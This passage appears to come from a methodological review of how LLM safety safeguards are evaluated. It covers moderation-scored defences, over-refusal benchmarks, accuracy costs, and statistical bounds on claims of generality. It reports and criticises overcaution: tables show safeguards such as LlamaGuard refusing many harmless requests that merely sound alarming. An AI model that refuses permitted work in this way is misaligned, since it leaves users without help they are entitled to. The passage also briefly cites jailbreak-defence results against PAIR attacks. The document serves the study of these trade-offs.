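Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, instead score each answer by its worst category. OpenAI's moderation service rates the text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, and they take the highest rating. Their method adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the prompt and leaves the choice of tokens alone, so it isn't a decoding-time constraint in the usual sense. It generates an answer, estimates which small changes to the vectors would lower the highest rating, and repeats until that rating is below 0.1 or ten rounds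 have passed.

The table gives the mean and maximum of these worst-category ratings over all requests, and the number of requests whose answers the service flagged as harmful. The SmoothLLM baseline randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

| Model and requests | Defence | Mean | Maximum | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, 400 direct requests | None | 0.055 | 0.706 | 17 |
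| | SmoothLLM | 0.035 | 0.811 | 13 |
| | Saglam and Kalogerias | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-1B, 2,000 disguised requests | None | 0.137 | 0.946 | 278 |
| | Saglam and Kalogerias | 0.065 | 0.844 | 59 |

SmoothLLM lowered the mean by about a third, but the worst answer got worse. On Gemma, Saglam and Kalogerias's own method halved the mean, but one answer was still rated 0.844. Both would look like clear improvements if only the mean were reported.

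The zero for Llama is weaker evidence than it would be with an independent grader, because the method searches for answers that the moderation service accepts and the same service grades them. A different grader might find harm that the service missed. The service's categories also concern abuse, sex, violence, self-harm and illicit acts, so a copied chapter or a false statement could pass.

The choice between two reasonable graders can change a result substantially. Chawla and colleagues scored the unprotected Llama-3.1-8B at 16.9% by counting refusal phrases. The benchmarks' official judges scored it at 49.1% because they classify incoherent text as harmless. A safeguard appears to help much less when the starting point is 49.1%.

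### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A model can get a perfect score on a set of harmful requests by refusing everything. Tests of over-refusal therefore use harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

Chawla and colleagues compared several safeguards on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. These included a fixed opening, which starts every answer with the same words; LlamaGuard, a classifier that filters finished answers; and AlignBeam with three candidate answers. OR-Bench-Hard and JBB-Benign contain harmless requests, so a lower percentage is better on those two.

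| Method | SORRY-Bench, refused | OR-Bench-Hard, refused | JBB-Benign, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety instruction | 15.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Fixed opening | 63.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| LlamaGuard | 83.4 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| AlignBeam | 61.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

AlignBeam refused fewer harmless requests than LlamaGuard but also fewer harmful ones. Its results are very close to those of the fixed opening, which needs no second model. The two methods differ by three answers on JBB-Benign, which has only 100 requests. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the fixed opening refused slightly more harmful requests than AlignBeam.

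XSTest contains 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Chawla and colleagues list it as a test of harmless requests but give its size as 450, which is the full set. If their refusal rate covers all 450, a model that refused every harmful request and no harmless ones would score 44%. In that case, most of the rise they report for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.6% to 40.0%, may be correct refusals.

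Shen and colleagues avoid this problem on XSTest by counting both harmless requests refused and harmful requests accepted as errors. They also use FalseReject, which contains only harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives each model's error rate on XSTest and the percentage of FalseReject requests it accepted.

| Defence | XSTest errors: Vicuna-7B | XSTest errors: Llama 3.1-8B | XSTest errors: Qwen3-8B | FalseReject accepted: Vicuna-7B | FalseReject accepted: Llama 3.1-8B | FalseReject accepted: Qwen3-8B |
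|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 79.2 | 22.0 | 60.0 |
| Self-Reminder | 18.7 | 32.4 | 11.9 | 63.9 | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| SafeDecoding | 25.0 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 49.9 | 29.7 | 49.9 |
| NGSD | 18.2 | 21.8 | 15.8 | 65.0 | 16.5 | 45.1 |

In Shen and colleagues' own results, all three models accepted fewer harmless requests with NGSD than without protection, and the fall on Qwen3 was about 15 points. This contradicts their claim that NGSD reduces unsafe output "without increasing false rejection". NGSD also cut the success rate of PAIR attacks on Qwen3 from 26% to 8%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a service faces attackers and how often ordinary users ask it harmless questions that sound alarming.

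A safeguard's effect also depends on the base model. Llama 3.1 accepted only 22.0% of the harmless FalseReject requests without a safeguard. SafeDecoding raised that to 29.7% but lowered the acceptance rate for the other two models, so a test on Llama 3.1 alone would have been wrong about the direction of the effect on the others.

Safeguards can also reduce performance on ordinary tasks. With SafeDecoding, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 81.5% to 68.7% on Llama 3.1 and from 93.2% to 82.3% on Qwen3. In Banerjee and colleagues' earlier tests on Llama 2, SafeDecoding had lowered general knowledge scores by only about one point. Mathematics may suffer more because each answer depends on a chain of steps, so one altered token can make it wrong.

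### What a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard succeeds on every constraint in a study. To see how many other constraints it might fail on, imagine a large collection of constraint types and let f be the share on which it fails. If researchers draw n types at random, the chance that they see no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

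| Constraint types tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 45 | 6% |
| 59 | 5% |

A method that never fails on two constraint types, such as toxicity and copying, could therefore still fail on most others. Testing more prompts doesn't help, because n counts constraint types. Dong and colleagues tested LLMSafeGuard on 384 prompts, but n is still 2. A single failure in 17 types also raises the bound from 16% to about 25%.

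These bounds are too optimistic for real studies because researchers don't draw constraints at random. They choose constraints that already have labelled data and a grader, and a constraint that is easy to label is probably also easier for a scorer to learn. They may also adjust a method until it works on the chosen constraints, which would partly explain the clean record.

Related constraints add less information than their number suggests. A model may refuse to help with fraud, burglary and malware because of one general ability to recognise criminal requests, so success on one makes success on the others likely. Statisticians often correct for this with an effective sample size,

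n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results. With ρ at 0.5, 45 categories count as about two independent ones, and the upper bound goes from 6% back to 78%. The formula was designed for averages, so this is only a rough conversion, but it shows how little a long list of similar harms can prove about copying or privacy.

Each result in the record is also uncertain. If a category has ten requests and the safeguard handles all of them, its failure rate in that category could still be as high as 26% by the same calculation.

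### Evidence for a claim of generality

A convincing study would start from a list of constraints that somebody else compiled for another purpose, such as the 5,000 rules behind DynaBench. It would sample constraints from that list at random before tuning anything, and set some of them aside until the method was final. The bounds above would then apply, though only to rules like those on the list. The study should state what the operator had to supply for each constraint, since a method that needs 100,000 labelled answers per rule is less useful for new rules than one that needs a sentence.

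To test claims about spillover among toxicity, copying and personal data, for example, researchers would need to fit a safeguard to each constraint and test all three safeguards on all three kinds of violation. The three results for safeguards tested on their own constraints would measure method transfer, and the other six would measure spillover protection.

Every cell in the results table should report the number of prompts and the violation rate with and without the safeguard, as scored by a grader that was not used to train or steer the decoder. The baselines should include an instruction, a fixed opening, and the instruction combined with the decoder. Where the constraint covers several kinds of harm, the study should report the violation rate for the worst category as well as the average.

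Safety and usefulness have to be measured on the same answers, as in CodeGuard+, because separate averages can't show whether the safe answers were also the useful ones. The harmless requests should also come close to what each constraint forbids, such as asking for a pizzeria's phone number under a ban on personal data, or for a summary of the protected book under a ban on copying.
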